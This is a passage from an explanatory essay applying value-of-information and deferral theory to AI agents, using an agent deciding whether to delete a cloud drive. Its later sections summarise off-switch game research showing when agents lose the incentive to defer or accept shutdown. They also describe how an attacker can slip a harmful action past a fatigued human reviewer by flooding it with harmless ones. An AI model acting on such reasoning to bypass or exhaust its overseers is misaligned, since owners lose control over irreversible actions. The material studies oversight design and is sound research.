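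Böttcher and Felder define the testing thresholds as the probabilities at which the value of a check equals its cost, and show that a test's value is highest at the action threshold. For the log check, which costs 0.5, the testing thresholds are 32% and 99.5%. Böttcher and Felder trace part of the formula to the philosopher Charles Peirce, who in 1884 calculated the average profit from predicting tornadoes as the gain from correct warnings minus the loss from false ones. Peirce considered only cases in which people would take no precautions without a forecast, so his calculation covers the lower testing threshold but not the upper one.

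The agent can use the same calculation to compare sources of information. Suppose asking the owner costs 2 and always reveals whether the drive is in use. At 95%, asking is worth 7.5 after costs and checking the log is worth 8.3, so the agent should check the log even though it is sometimes wrong. Below about 70%, the log's mistakes matter enough that the owner's answer is worth the extra 1.5. At 25%, the log isn't worth checking, but asking the owner still gains 0.5.

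Cheap tests can also be the best choice in medicine. Böttcher and Felder compare a $19 stool test that detects 73% of bowel cancers with a $649 one that detects 93% but gives more false alarms. If 2% of the people tested have cancer, and the benefit of treating a cancer is more than 20 times the harm of treating a healthy person, the $19 test alone is better than any other test or combination they considered.

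### Information that cannot change the decision

A check is worth nothing if the agent would do the same thing whatever the result. Allenbrand (2026) proves this in *DECIDE-Lab*, a framework for choosing laboratory tests. Suppose leaving the drive alone is the best option after every possible result. The agent then leaves it alone with or without the check, so the average outcome is the same, but running the check uses resources and leaves the agent worse off. Apart from the resources it uses, a check that the agent interprets correctly can't have a negative value, because the agent is free to ignore the result.

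*DECIDE-Lab* has a worked example with a patient who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctor should give antibiotics if the probability of bacterial sepsis is above 35.5%. It is 30% at first, and a positive result on a blood test for procalcitonin, a marker of bacterial infection, raises it to 61%. The doctor could then measure lactate, which would move the probability to 75% or 52%. That is a large difference, but the doctor should treat the patient in both cases, so the lactate test has no value here and its cost is wasted. Before the procalcitonin result, the same lactate test would have been worth more than it cost. (Allenbrand chose the utilities and the accuracy of the lactate test for illustration.)

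*The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a primer for physicians, describes a man with typical angina (chest pain brought on by exertion) who has a 90% chance of coronary artery disease. An abnormal exercise test would raise this to 98%, and a normal one would lower it to 76%. Most physicians would start medical treatment at a probability well below 76%, so neither result would change their decision to treat.

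This result conflicts with how many people think about tests. According to *Why Most Australians Consider It Valuable to Find Harmless Abnormalities* (2026), people commonly want a diagnostic test even after learning that it has risks and no clinical benefit, possibly because they believe that any information from a test is valuable. Some of these preferences are consistent with decision theory. If a patient would sleep better after a normal result, the calculation should include that benefit. Information can also help with a later decision. For example, an agent that finds out which team owns an abandoned drive may need that information when it gets to the team's other drives. But the agent has to be reasonably likely to face the later decision. Otherwise almost any search could be justified because its result might be useful.

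### Reducing uncertainty and improving the decision

It is tempting to have an agent investigate whatever it is most unsure about. Entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory, is highest when all the possibilities are equally likely. With two possibilities it is 1 bit at 50% and 0 when the agent is certain. The value of information follows a different pattern:

| Probability that the drive is abandoned | Entropy in bits | Value of perfect information | Value of the log check before its cost |
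|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.29 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 5 | 2.85 |
| 95% | 0.29 | 9.5 | 8.8 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 99.9% | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0 |

The agent is equally uncertain at 5% and at 95%, but perfect information is worth 19 times as much at 95%. It is also worth more at 95% than at 50%, even though the agent is much less uncertain at 95%. If an agent can check only a few drives and picks those with the highest entropy, it would check the ones near 50% and miss the ones near 95%, where the check is worth about three times as much.

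Ranking checks by how much entropy they remove can go wrong too. Suppose the agent thinks the drive is 50% likely to be abandoned, and can use the drive's name to judge whether it is. If that judgment is right 90% of the time for both abandoned and live drives, the probability moves to 90% or 10%, which removes more than half of the entropy. But the agent leaves the drive alone in both cases, so checking the name is worth nothing. The agent could instead look for a deletion request from the owner. If 30% of abandoned drives have one and live drives never do, this check removes only about a sixth of the entropy, because the agent usually finds nothing. But 15% of the time it finds a request and can safely delete the drive, so the check is worth 1.5 on average.

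Economists and engineers have long differed over this. In *Efficient Choice of Information Services*, the economist Jacob Marschak tried to reconcile the economists and statisticians who study good decisions with the communication engineers who created information theory. One section is titled "No role for entropy formulas?" An agent can, however, calculate entropy without knowing B or H, so reducing entropy may be a reasonable substitute when the agent has no idea of the stakes or will use the information for many unrelated decisions. For the drive, the agent has estimates of both B and H and has no reason to ignore them.

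### Graded results and too little testing

So far, checking the log has had two possible results. A real access log shows a date, and somebody has to decide how long a drive must go unused before it counts as abandoned. McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein (1975) made this point about medical tests with results on a scale. The best cutoff depends on whether the doctor wants to limit harm to health, limit spending or get the most information from the test. Fixed cutoffs remain common because they are convenient. According to *Beyond single cut-off values in ultrasound*, they became popular in ultrasound because they simplified reports and supported decisions at a time when measurements varied with the operator.

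Assuming a fixed cutoff for a positive result makes a test look less useful than it is. Mungan shows in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) that Pauker and Kassirer's derivation implicitly assumes a fixed sensitivity and false-positive rate. When a test gives graded results, the best cutoff depends on the probability of disease before the test. Ignoring this makes the lower testing threshold too high, the upper one too low, or both, so doctors who follow the model order too few tests.

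The access log can illustrate the argument. Suppose the dates are distributed like this:

| Time since anyone last used the drive | Share of abandoned drives | Share of drives in use |
|---|---|---|
| More than a year | 60% | 0.1% |
| Three months to a year | 35% | 1.9% |
| A week to three months | 4.5% | 18% |
| Less than a week | 0.5% | 80% |

A cutoff of three months gives the rates used so far, 95% and 2%. If the probability of abandonment is 20% before the check, a report of "abandoned" raises it only to 92%. The agent would leave the drive alone whatever the report, so a check that gives only the report has no value. If the agent also sees the date of last use, and nobody has used the drive for more than a year, the probability rises to 99.3% and the agent should delete the drive. Taking into account how often that happens, a check that shows the date gains about 0.5 on average after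 its cost.

With a cutoff of one year, the lower testing threshold falls from 32% to 11%. An agent that is almost certain the drive is abandoned should change its mind only if somebody used it within the past week. With a one-week cutoff, the upper testing threshold rises slightly, from 99.5% to 99.6%.

*The Use of Diagnostic Tests* gives a rule for finding the best cutoff, and de Paula, Mouriño and Domingues (2026), in *Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection*, likewise argue that a cutoff should reflect how common the disease is and how harmful each kind of mistake is. For the drive, a result counts as "abandoned" if its likelihood ratio exceeds H/B divided by the current odds. At a probability of 20%, the odds are 0.25, so the likelihood ratio must exceed 76. More than a year without use passes, with a ratio of 600, but three months to a year does not, with a ratio of about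 18. An agent can avoid choosing a cutoff by using the date of last use to update its probability and comparing the new probability with 95%.

A clinician's blog post, *When “Positive” and “Negative” Aren’t Enough*, applies similar reasoning to a blood test for tuberculosis. At the published cutoff, a positive result means a 51% chance of tuberculosis and a negative result means a 6% chance. The author would order a sputum test in both cases, so the blood test changes nothing. The author then uses the scores themselves instead of the cutoff, skipping the sputum test below a 1% chance of tuberculosis and treating at once above 60%. The blood test would then change the next step for an estimated 64% of patients. That figure is approximate because the author did not have individual patients' data. It is also probably too high, because the 1% and 60% are averages for everyone beyond each score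 boundary, and patients just beyond a boundary don't meet the threshold themselves.

Mungan's result concerns the range of probabilities over which a test is worth using, and does not imply that doctors order too few tests overall. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, used a machine-learning model to predict which patients were having a heart attack, and compared the predictions with doctors' testing decisions. They found that doctors tested many patients whose risk was predictably low and who did not benefit, and also failed to test patients whose risk was predictably high. An agent could likewise check too many drives near 5% and too few near 98%. Checking more drives at every probability would fix only the second error.

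### Checks that do harm or mislead

Some tests are harmful in themselves. In Böttcher and Felder's figures, a colonoscopy perforates the bowel in 0.04% of patients, and 7.5% of those patients die, or 3 in every 100,000 examinations. The formulas can include such harms in T, but they assume T is the same whether or not the patient has the disease. The harm from an agent's test may depend on what is true. For example, an agent could find out whether anybody uses a drive by disconnecting it for a day and waiting for complaints. Suppose this always gives the right answer, and the harm is 0.5 if the drive is abandoned and 20 if it is in use. If the probability that the drive is abandoned is 92%, the test has a net value of 7.1, compared with 7.9 for checking the log, so the log is the better choice even though it is less accurate.

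A check can also do harm by taking time. Merck Manuals' *Understanding Medical Tests and Test Results* warns that a wrong result can delay treatment, and waiting for a correct one can too. In the earlier example of a password that may have leaked, B is 190 and H is 10. At a probability of 50%, perfect information would be worth 5, because it would avoid disabling a safe password half of the time. If getting the information takes an hour, and an intruder could do damage worth 20 in that hour, waiting leads to damage of 10 on average, so the agent should disable the password first and investigate afterwards. Allenbrand notes that the same can happen with sepsis. Assigning more harm to a missed case in the model does not always favour more testing, because it can make waiting for the result too dangerous.

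Correlated tests cause a different problem when an agent makes several checks in a row. Suppose the probability that the drive is abandoned is 20%, and the log, using the three-month cutoff, shows "abandoned", which raises the probability to 92%. The agent then checks a dashboard, which also shows "abandoned". If the agent treats this as independent evidence of the same quality, it calculates a probability of 99.8% and deletes the drive. But if the dashboard gets its data from the log, the probability is still 92%, and the deletion loses about 5.5 on average. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* recommends measuring a second test's accuracy separately in patients who tested positive on the first and in those who tested negative, and notes that researchers seldom do this. Böttcher and Felder's calculations for combined tests also assume independence, which they list as a limitation.

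Estimates of a test's error rates may be wrong. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* lists 13 studies of how well CT scans detect lung cancer that has spread to the centre of the chest. Measured sensitivity ranged from 29% to 95%, and the false-positive rate from 2% to 54%. In the study with the lowest sensitivity, a positive scan was more common among patients whose cancer had not spread, so it was evidence against spread.

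For the drive, the false-positive rate matters most because H is so large. If that rate is 5% instead of 2%, the lower testing threshold rises from 32% to 53%, while the upper one hardly changes. An agent that had found the log wrong for one of 50 live drives would estimate the rate at 2%, but it could easily get the same result if the true rate were 5%.

The estimate may also come from the wrong drives. Böttcher and Felder caution that researchers measured the accuracy of their prostate cancer tests in men who already had raised levels of a warning marker, and that the tests may do worse in men at lower risk. A test of the log's accuracy on all the company's live drives will include many that people use every day, which the log rarely gets wrong. But the live drives that an agent mistakes for abandoned are mostly ones people seldom use, such as the one for the yearly audit. If the log wrongly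 reports 20% of those as abandoned, the lower testing threshold is 81%. An agent that starts at 50% and follows the log would then lose an average of 14.75 per drive instead of gaining the 2.35 it expected.

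## When to hand the decision to a person

Asking the drive's owner whether it is in use and handing the owner the decision both carry a penalty of 2. If the owner always knows the answer, the two options are equally good, because the agent would follow the answer anyway. They differ when the owner can be wrong, because an agent that only asked can still act against the answer.

### Chow's rule

Chow's 1970 rule for classifiers gives the simplest threshold for deferring. Suppose a wrong answer costs E, a right one costs nothing, and handing the case over costs c whatever happens next. If the agent's best answer has probability p of being right, giving it loses (1 − p) × E on average. Deferring is better when that is more than c, which means when

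p < 1 − c / E

If an error has a loss of 100 and deferring to a person has a loss of 20, the agent should answer only when it is more than 80% sure. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the same ratio to show that the agent needs to know only whether its probability of being right is above 80%, not the exact figure. For example, it should answer whether that probability is 88% or 96%.

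The agent can make two errors with the drive, and their losses differ, so the rule gives two thresholds. Deleting a drive in use loses 190, so the agent should defer rather than delete when the probability that the drive is abandoned is below 1 − 2/190, or 98.9%. Leaving an abandoned drive alone forgoes 10, so the agent should defer rather than leave it when the probability that it is in use is below 1 − 2/10, or 80%, which means the probability that it is abandoned is above 20%. Without the access log, the agent should therefore defer when the probability of abandonment is between 20% and 98.9%.

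The cost of deferring can vary from case to case, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with such a cost. If waking the owner at night costs 8, the agent should do it only when the probability that the drive is safe to delete is between 80% and 95.8%. It should leave the drive alone below that range and delete it above. At a cost of 9.5 the range disappears, because perfect information about this drive is worth at most 9.5.

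*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that the rule is optimal only when the probabilities are known exactly, which they never are in practice. The rule also assigns a fixed penalty to a deferred case and treats it as closed, although somebody still has to decide it.

### LookOut's thresholds for asking

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied expected utility to a program that could act, ask or do nothing. The program, LookOut, was a scheduling assistant for Microsoft's email program, Outlook. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to see the calendar or make an appointment, using a text classifier initially trained on about 500 calendar-related messages and 500 unrelated ones. LookOut could then wait, ask whether the user wanted help, or open the calendar and fill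 in the appointment.

Horvitz drew the expected utility of each option as a straight line, with the probability that the user wants help on the horizontal axis. Acting is the best option if the user wants help and the worst if not, so its line rises steeply. Asking is a little worse than acting when the user wants help and much better when the user doesn't, so its line is flatter. The best option at any probability is the one whose line is highest there. The line for asking crosses the line for doing nothing at one threshold and the line for acting at another. For the drive, the three lines are:

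Leave it alone: 0

Ask the owner: 10p − 2

Delete it: 200p − 190

The line for asking crosses the other two at 20% and 98.9%, the thresholds from Chow's rule. If the drawbacks of asking were large enough to put its line below the point where the other two cross, asking would not be the best choice at any probability.

The thresholds depend on the user's situation. An unwanted calendar window does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so LookOut required a higher probability before acting. When the user was in a hurry, failing to help did more harm, so the threshold was lower. Users could set the two thresholds directly, or enter their own utilities and have LookOut calculate the thresholds.

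Horvitz also tried to make questions less annoying. People took longer to turn to the calendar when a message was longer, up to a limit, so LookOut waited longer before offering help with long messages. If the user ignored the offer, LookOut withdrew it after a time that depended on how likely the user was to want help. If LookOut couldn't determine the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week instead of picking one. An agent can similarly hold its question about the drive until the owner is between meetings, or label the drive instead of deleting it.

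With the access log as a fourth option, the best step for each probability is:

| Probability that the drive is abandoned | Best step |
|---|---|
| Below 20% | Leave it alone |
| 20% to 70% | Ask the owner |
| 70% to 99.5% | Check the log and follow it |
| Above 99.5% | Delete it |

These ranges assume that the agent takes one step and then decides, although it could check the log and then ask the owner. They also assume that the owner is never wrong.

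### When the person makes mistakes

Suppose the owner is right most of the time, but keeps 5% of abandoned drives and releases 1% of drives in use. Deferring is then worth:

p × 0.95 × 10 − (1 − p) × 0.01 × 190 − 2 = 11.4p − 3.9

The agent should never defer to the owner here, whatever the probability p that the drive is unused. Checking the log is worth 13.3p − 4.3, which is more than deferring is worth when p is above 21%. Deferring is worth more than leaving the drive alone only when p is above 34%, and checking the log is better than deferring throughout that range. The agent should therefore leave the drive alone when p is below 32%, check the log when p is between 32% and 99.5%, and delete the drive when p is higher. The owner is more accurate than the log, which wrongly clears 2% of drives in use. But where the log is worth checking, that extra accuracy adds at most 1.3, and asking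 the owner reduces the value by 1.5 more than checking the log does.

In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) present a method for deciding when to defer that takes into account that the person may be wrong. They give the example of a program that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but is bad at recognising the kind without pigment. Under Chow's rule, the program would pass those cases to a doctor because its confidence is low. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the program should make the diagnosis itself. Madras and his coauthors call their approach learning to defer, and prove that it gives the same result as Chow's if the person's loss is the same in every case.

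Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the best possible rule for the case where all errors are equally bad and deferring is free. The program should defer when the person's chance of being right is at least as high as its own. They note that a cost for consulting the person is easy to add. With a cost of c and an error cost of E, the program should defer when

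program's chance of being right < person's chance of being right − c / E

If the person is always right, this is Chow's rule.

The agent should therefore defer when the person would do enough better than it would, which may not be when the agent is least sure. Suppose the log is unavailable and the agent has two drives to deal with. The first is 50% likely to be abandoned. It belonged to a team that has left the company, so its new owner can only guess, and would release 60% of such drives if they were abandoned and 10% if they were in use. Deferring is worth 3 − 9.5 − 2 = −8.5. The second drive is 90% likely to be abandoned, and its owner set it up personally and certainly knows whether it is. Deferring is worth 9 − 2 = 7. If the agent couldn't ask the owners, it should leave both drives alone, for a value of 0. An agent that defers on its most uncertain case would pick the first drive and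 do harm on average. Lin and colleagues make a related point about agents in the middle of a task, that the chance of failure matters less than whether stepping in now would change the outcome.

To apply the rule, an agent needs an estimate of how good the person is at each kind of case. Mozannar and Sontag's program learns this from a sample of the person's past decisions while learning its own task. In their example, there are two groups of cases, an expert gets every case in the larger group right, and the program can only separate classes with a straight line. A program that first learns to classify every case is likely to do badly on both groups, but one that learns its task and the expert's strengths together can leave the larger group to the expert and specialise in the smaller one. A company that buys a finished agent usually can't retrain it this way, but it can compare the agent's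 record with the owner's for different kinds of drive.

Madras and his coauthors tested learning to defer with three simulated decision makers: one accurate but indifferent to fairness, one strongly biased, and one whose accuracy varied between groups. The method improved the accuracy or fairness of the whole system even when the decision maker was biased or inconsistent. The decision makers' behaviour was partly artificial because real decision data were hard to get.

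### The off-switch game

A doctor can be wrong about whether a patient has cancer, but the owner of a drive may have a say in what counts as the right decision about it. For example, an owner may know that a drive is unused and still keep it because an auditor might want it, a reason the agent did not know about.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied an agent that is unsure what a person wants. The agent can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the agent off. The action is worth U to the person, and being switched off is worth 0. The argument for waiting has five premises:

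1. The agent's only goal is to do what is best for the person.
2. The agent does not know U, which could be positive or negative.
3. The person allows the action if U is zero or more, and otherwise switches the agent off.
4. Waiting costs nothing.
5. The agent has no other way to find out about U.

If the agent waits, the person allows the good actions and stops the bad ones. Compared with acting immediately, waiting avoids the harm from bad actions. Compared with switching itself off, it gains the benefit of good ones. The gain over the better of these two alternatives is the smaller of the two amounts:

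the lesser of P(U > 0) × (average benefit when U > 0) and P(U < 0) × (average harm when U < 0)

The gain from waiting can't be negative, and it is positive whenever the agent thinks U could be positive or negative. For a drive that is 98% likely to be abandoned, the two amounts are 9.8 and 3.8, so waiting gains 3.8. That is also the value of perfect information, and Hadfield-Menell and his coauthors say their reasoning is exactly analogous to the theorem that information never has a negative expected value.

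*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An AI assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice, and estimates that the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice says yes 60% of the time, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18.

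The conclusion depends mostly on the second and third premises. An agent that is certain of U gains nothing by waiting, and does worse by waiting if the person might choose wrongly. Hadfield-Menell and his coauthors conclude that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct. But they do not recommend making agents as uncertain as possible. In their simulations, an agent more uncertain than its evidence warranted had a stronger incentive to wait but produced less value. The loss was greater when the agent had more actions to choose from.

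### Human error in the off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and his coauthors relax the third premise themselves. They consider a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, and say that it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch. To model human error, they assume that the person sometimes chooses wrongly, mostly when little is at stake. If the agent's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is:

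σ² × s − |μ| × P(correction)

Here s is the average rate at which the person becomes more likely to allow the action as U rises, and P(correction) is the probability that the person overrules the agent's best guess. The first term is what the agent gains because the person's choice depends on U. The second is what the agent would lose if the person overruled it at random. For the car, σ² is small because the car has little uncertainty about where it should go, and s is small because a toddler can't tell good driving from bad.

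Later papers relaxed the assumptions about the person's mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the agent's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) concludes that if the person is only partly rational, the agent defers only if it is uncertain, and may not defer even then.

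Neth shows that a small chance of error can remove the incentive to ask. Suppose Rob now thinks the hotel's value to Alice is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking it immediately is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if Alice's answer always reflects what she wants. If her answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, because Rob mishears her or she deceives herself, Rob does better by booking without asking.

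The theorem about free information still holds here, because an agent that defers gets information but also gives up the option of acting against the answer. In the example of the drive with a fallible owner, at a probability of 99.9%, deleting the drive is worth 9.8 and deferring is worth 7.5. If the agent only asks the owner's opinion, it should delete the drive whatever the owner says, since a "keep" would lower the probability only to 98%. Asking is then worth 7.8, which is better than deferring but worse than deleting the drive without asking.

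That calculation is reasonable if the 99.9% is accurate, but an agent that is badly wrong about the drive will ignore the owner for the same reason. Neth therefore argues that the game fails at its purpose, which was to make agents safe without anybody having to specify human preferences exactly. Somebody must instead give the agent the right beliefs about those preferences, which is probably just as hard. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, had given examples in which a programmer's error in the agent's model of human preferences removes the agent's incentive to obey a shutdown command. Carey suggests looking for systems that obey under weaker assumptions, for instance as long as one small, verified component works. For the drive, that component could be a rule in the cloud provider's software that blocks deletion until the owner approves it, whatever the agent has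 calculated.

### What the agent knows and the person doesn't

Even a person who never makes a mistake can lack information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example about deleting files. A person's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the person knows which. The agent has obtained code to delete the files, and only the agent knows whether it was written for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

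| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits for permission, the person should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. Always waiting is therefore worth 1 on average, but running old code without asking and waiting only with new code is worth 7/4. The agent does better by sometimes not deferring, even though the person is perfectly rational and both want the same thing.

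The example depends on the agent being unable to tell the person which code it has. Garber and colleagues prove that if the agent can pass on everything it has observed, it can leave every decision to the person without loss. In the example, the person would then run the code only when it matched the version, for an average of 2. So a request to delete a drive should include what the agent has found, such as the date of last use. But Garber and colleagues also construct games in which giving the person more information, or adding a limited channel for messages, makes it optimal for the agent to defer less often, although the average result never gets worse.

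In practice, an agent's request for a decision often leaves out information the person needs to make it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an agent's action may not be in the action itself. For example, a command to share a folder can look harmless to someone who doesn't know that the agent copied customer records into it ten minutes earlier.

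### Limited attention

The off-switch game also assumes that a person's attention is unlimited and that using it has no downside. *The Oversight Game* (2025) treats deciding how to use limited oversight as a separate problem from working out what the person wants. An agent may know exactly which questions would be useful and still have more of them than the person has time to answer.

So far, we have subtracted 2 for each question to account for the owner's time. If the owner can answer only a few questions a day, each one also takes the place of another. Suppose the best question the agent has to leave out would have gained 4 after allowing for the owner's time. The agent should then subtract 6 for asking about this drive. Without the log, it should ask only between 60% and 96.8%, instead of between 20% and 98.9%. The range widens again when the owner has more time. When the owner is busy,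 the agent should therefore be willing to delete drives at somewhat lower confidence, and should leave many more of the doubtful ones alone.

In *ReDAct*, a small language model hands difficult steps to a larger one. Its designers choose how many calls to the larger model an average task may use, then pick the cutoff that comes closest to that number in trial runs. On the tasks they tested, deferring about 15% of steps was enough to match the larger model's results. This kind of budget is easy to set, but the cutoff does not change if mistakes become more harmful. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) considers both the harm from errors and people's workloads when dividing cases among several experts. It tests this method on a million synthetic bank account applications, 1.1% of them fraudulent.

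People also become less careful as they receive more requests. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, participants described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. A company that looks only at its approval records could mistake this for growing trust. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) calls the problem "approval fatigue", and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity consider it a core vulnerability.

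*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) provides the most concrete evidence of harm. It analyzes 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the agent's actions were approved automatically, often because the user would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, approving a routine-looking request to run a setup script allows whatever code the script contains. The reports can't show how often a prompt prevented damage, because they only cover cases where files were mishandled.

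Users who stop approving each step may still be paying attention. According to the Singapore Consensus, Anthropic's data suggest that experienced users auto-approve actions more often but also interrupt the agent more often. But many products offer few alternatives to step-by-step approval. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that often the only substitute for asking the user was to have another language model review the requests, and users had little or no control over that model.

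### When asking more makes things worse

Deferring to an owner who approves everything has the same result as deleting the drive without asking, but is worth 2 less. Even a moderate decline in the owner's attention matters. At a probability of 60%, deferring to the fallible owner described earlier is worth 2.9, but it is worth −0.1 if the owner gets tired and approves deleting 5% of drives in use instead of 1%.

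The agent's questions add to the owner's fatigue, so the penalty for asking one should include its effect on later answers. Suppose one more question raises the rate of wrong releases by a tenth of a percentage point for the next 20 drives, each 60% likely to be abandoned. The added harm is 20 × 0.4 × 0.001 × 190, or about 1.5, which raises the penalty from 2 to 3.5.

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated this effect with 125 actions by a coding agent, such as installing a package or deleting a folder. A language model scored each action's risk, and actions that scored above a cutoff went to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer was perfect up to a certain number of reviews, after which its reliability fell by 2 percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%.

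| Reviews before the reviewer tires | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when escalating everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, escalating everything was less safe than escalating about two thirds of the actions. Turan says this result follows from the assumption that the reviewer tires and is not a finding about real people. The percentages are also a poor guide for a working agent, because most of what real agents do is routine. Turan chose mostly hard cases and labelled 83 of the 125 actions as needing approval or a block.

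There is some evidence on how quickly people become less accurate as they work. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues also found nine people in an image-labelling project whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of a session. They were looking for people whose accuracy had fallen, so the nine cases show that this happens even in an easy task, but not how common it is. Neither group was approving an agent's actions, which may be more or less tiring.

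If a person's accuracy changes, the threshold for deferring to them should change with it. Mou and colleagues replace the fixed accuracy in Mozannar and Sontag's rule with the person's current accuracy, which their program estimates from the outcomes of the person's recent answers. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, base the estimate on how many cases the person has already handled. In their model, people improve while they warm up and then get worse. The program plans a whole session within a set limit on deferrals, and it may handle a moderately hard case itself so that the person is still fresh for a harder one later. Both methods did better than ones that assume constant accuracy, but both teams tested them on simulated people.

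An attacker can exploit a tired reviewer by hiding one harmful action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, the reviewer tires after 25 reviews. Under a policy that escalated 88% of routine actions, the harmful action got through 40% of the time once the attacker had added 50 harmless ones. A policy that escalated only 26% of routine actions kept the reviewer from tiring and stopped the attack until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions. With 250, it did no better than the first policy.

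## Repeated choices and steps that cannot be undone

Suppose a drive is only 10% likely to be abandoned. Checking the access log and following it loses 3 on average, and asking the owner loses 1, so neither seems worth doing. But checking the log and asking the owner only when the log indicates "abandoned" gains 0.2. The thresholds so far compare one step at a time, so they miss plans like this. They also don't account for how later steps in a long task build on earlier mistakes, or how some steps, such as a deletion, take away choices the agent would have had later.

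### Checking the log, then asking the owner

Suppose again that the owner is never wrong. Asking the owner straight away is worth 10p − 2, where p is the probability that the drive is abandoned. The agent could instead check the log first, leave the drive alone if the log reports "in use", and ask the owner otherwise. Compared with asking straight away, this has one advantage and two drawbacks:

- The agent saves 2 whenever the log reports "in use". This happens for 5% of abandoned drives and 98% of live ones, so the average saving is 2 × (0.05p + 0.98(1 − p)), or 1.96 − 1.86p.
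- The check costs 0.5.
- The agent forgoes 10 on the 5% of abandoned drives that the log misses, an average of 0.5p.

The difference is 1.46 − 2.36p, so checking first is better when p is below 62%. The whole plan is worth 7.64p − 0.54, which is positive when p is above 7%. When p is 7%, only about one drive in twelve has a log entry of "abandoned", so the agent seldom interrupts the owner. When it does, the drive is 78% likely to be abandoned.

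The same method gives the other boundaries:

| Probability that the drive is abandoned | Best plan |
|---|---|
| Below 7% | Leave it alone |
| 7% to 62% | Check the log, and ask the owner before deleting if it reports "abandoned" |
| 62% to 70% | Ask the owner straight away |
| 70% to 83% | Check the log and follow it |
| 83% to 99.7% | Check the log, delete if it reports "abandoned", and otherwise ask the owner |
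| Above 99.7% | Delete it |

When the agent could take only one step before deciding, it left every drive below 20% alone and asked the owner about every drive between 20% and 70%. It now investigates more drives but asks fewer questions. At 40%, for example, the log shows "abandoned" for 39% of drives, and the agent asks only about those. The gains per drive are modest. The best plan is worth 1.0 instead of 0 at 20%, and 8.1 instead of 7.9 at 92%.

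To find the best plan, the agent works backwards. It first decides what it would do after each possible log report, then decides whether the report is worth getting. Mathematicians call this dynamic programming.

### When to stop gathering evidence

An agent that can keep collecting evidence has to decide when it has enough, which is an optimal stopping problem. QuantEcon's lecture *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald's Problem* traces one version to the Second World War, when Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis were analysts in a US government statistics group at Columbia University. Abraham Wald solved it with the sequential probability ratio test, which he described in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

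The test decides between two hypotheses, here that a drive is abandoned and that it is in use. After each observation, the agent calculates the likelihood ratio for all the evidence so far, which measures how strongly that evidence favours "abandoned" over "in use". It stops and concludes "abandoned" if the ratio reaches an upper limit, or "in use" if the ratio falls to a lower one. Otherwise it makes another observation.

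The limits depend on how many mistakes are acceptable. Let α be the share of live drives that the test wrongly calls abandoned, and β the share of abandoned drives that it wrongly calls live. The formulas in Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* give approximately:

Upper limit = (1 − β) / α

Lower limit = β / (1 − α)

Suppose an abandoned drive goes untouched on 90% of days and one in use does on 45%. Each untouched day then doubles the ratio, and each active day divides it by 5.5. If α is 1% and β is 5%, the limits are 95 and about 0.05. Seven untouched days in a row raise the ratio to 128, and the agent concludes that the drive is abandoned. Two active days in a row lower it to 0.03, and the agent concludes that the drive is in use. A mix of untouched and active days usually takes longer.

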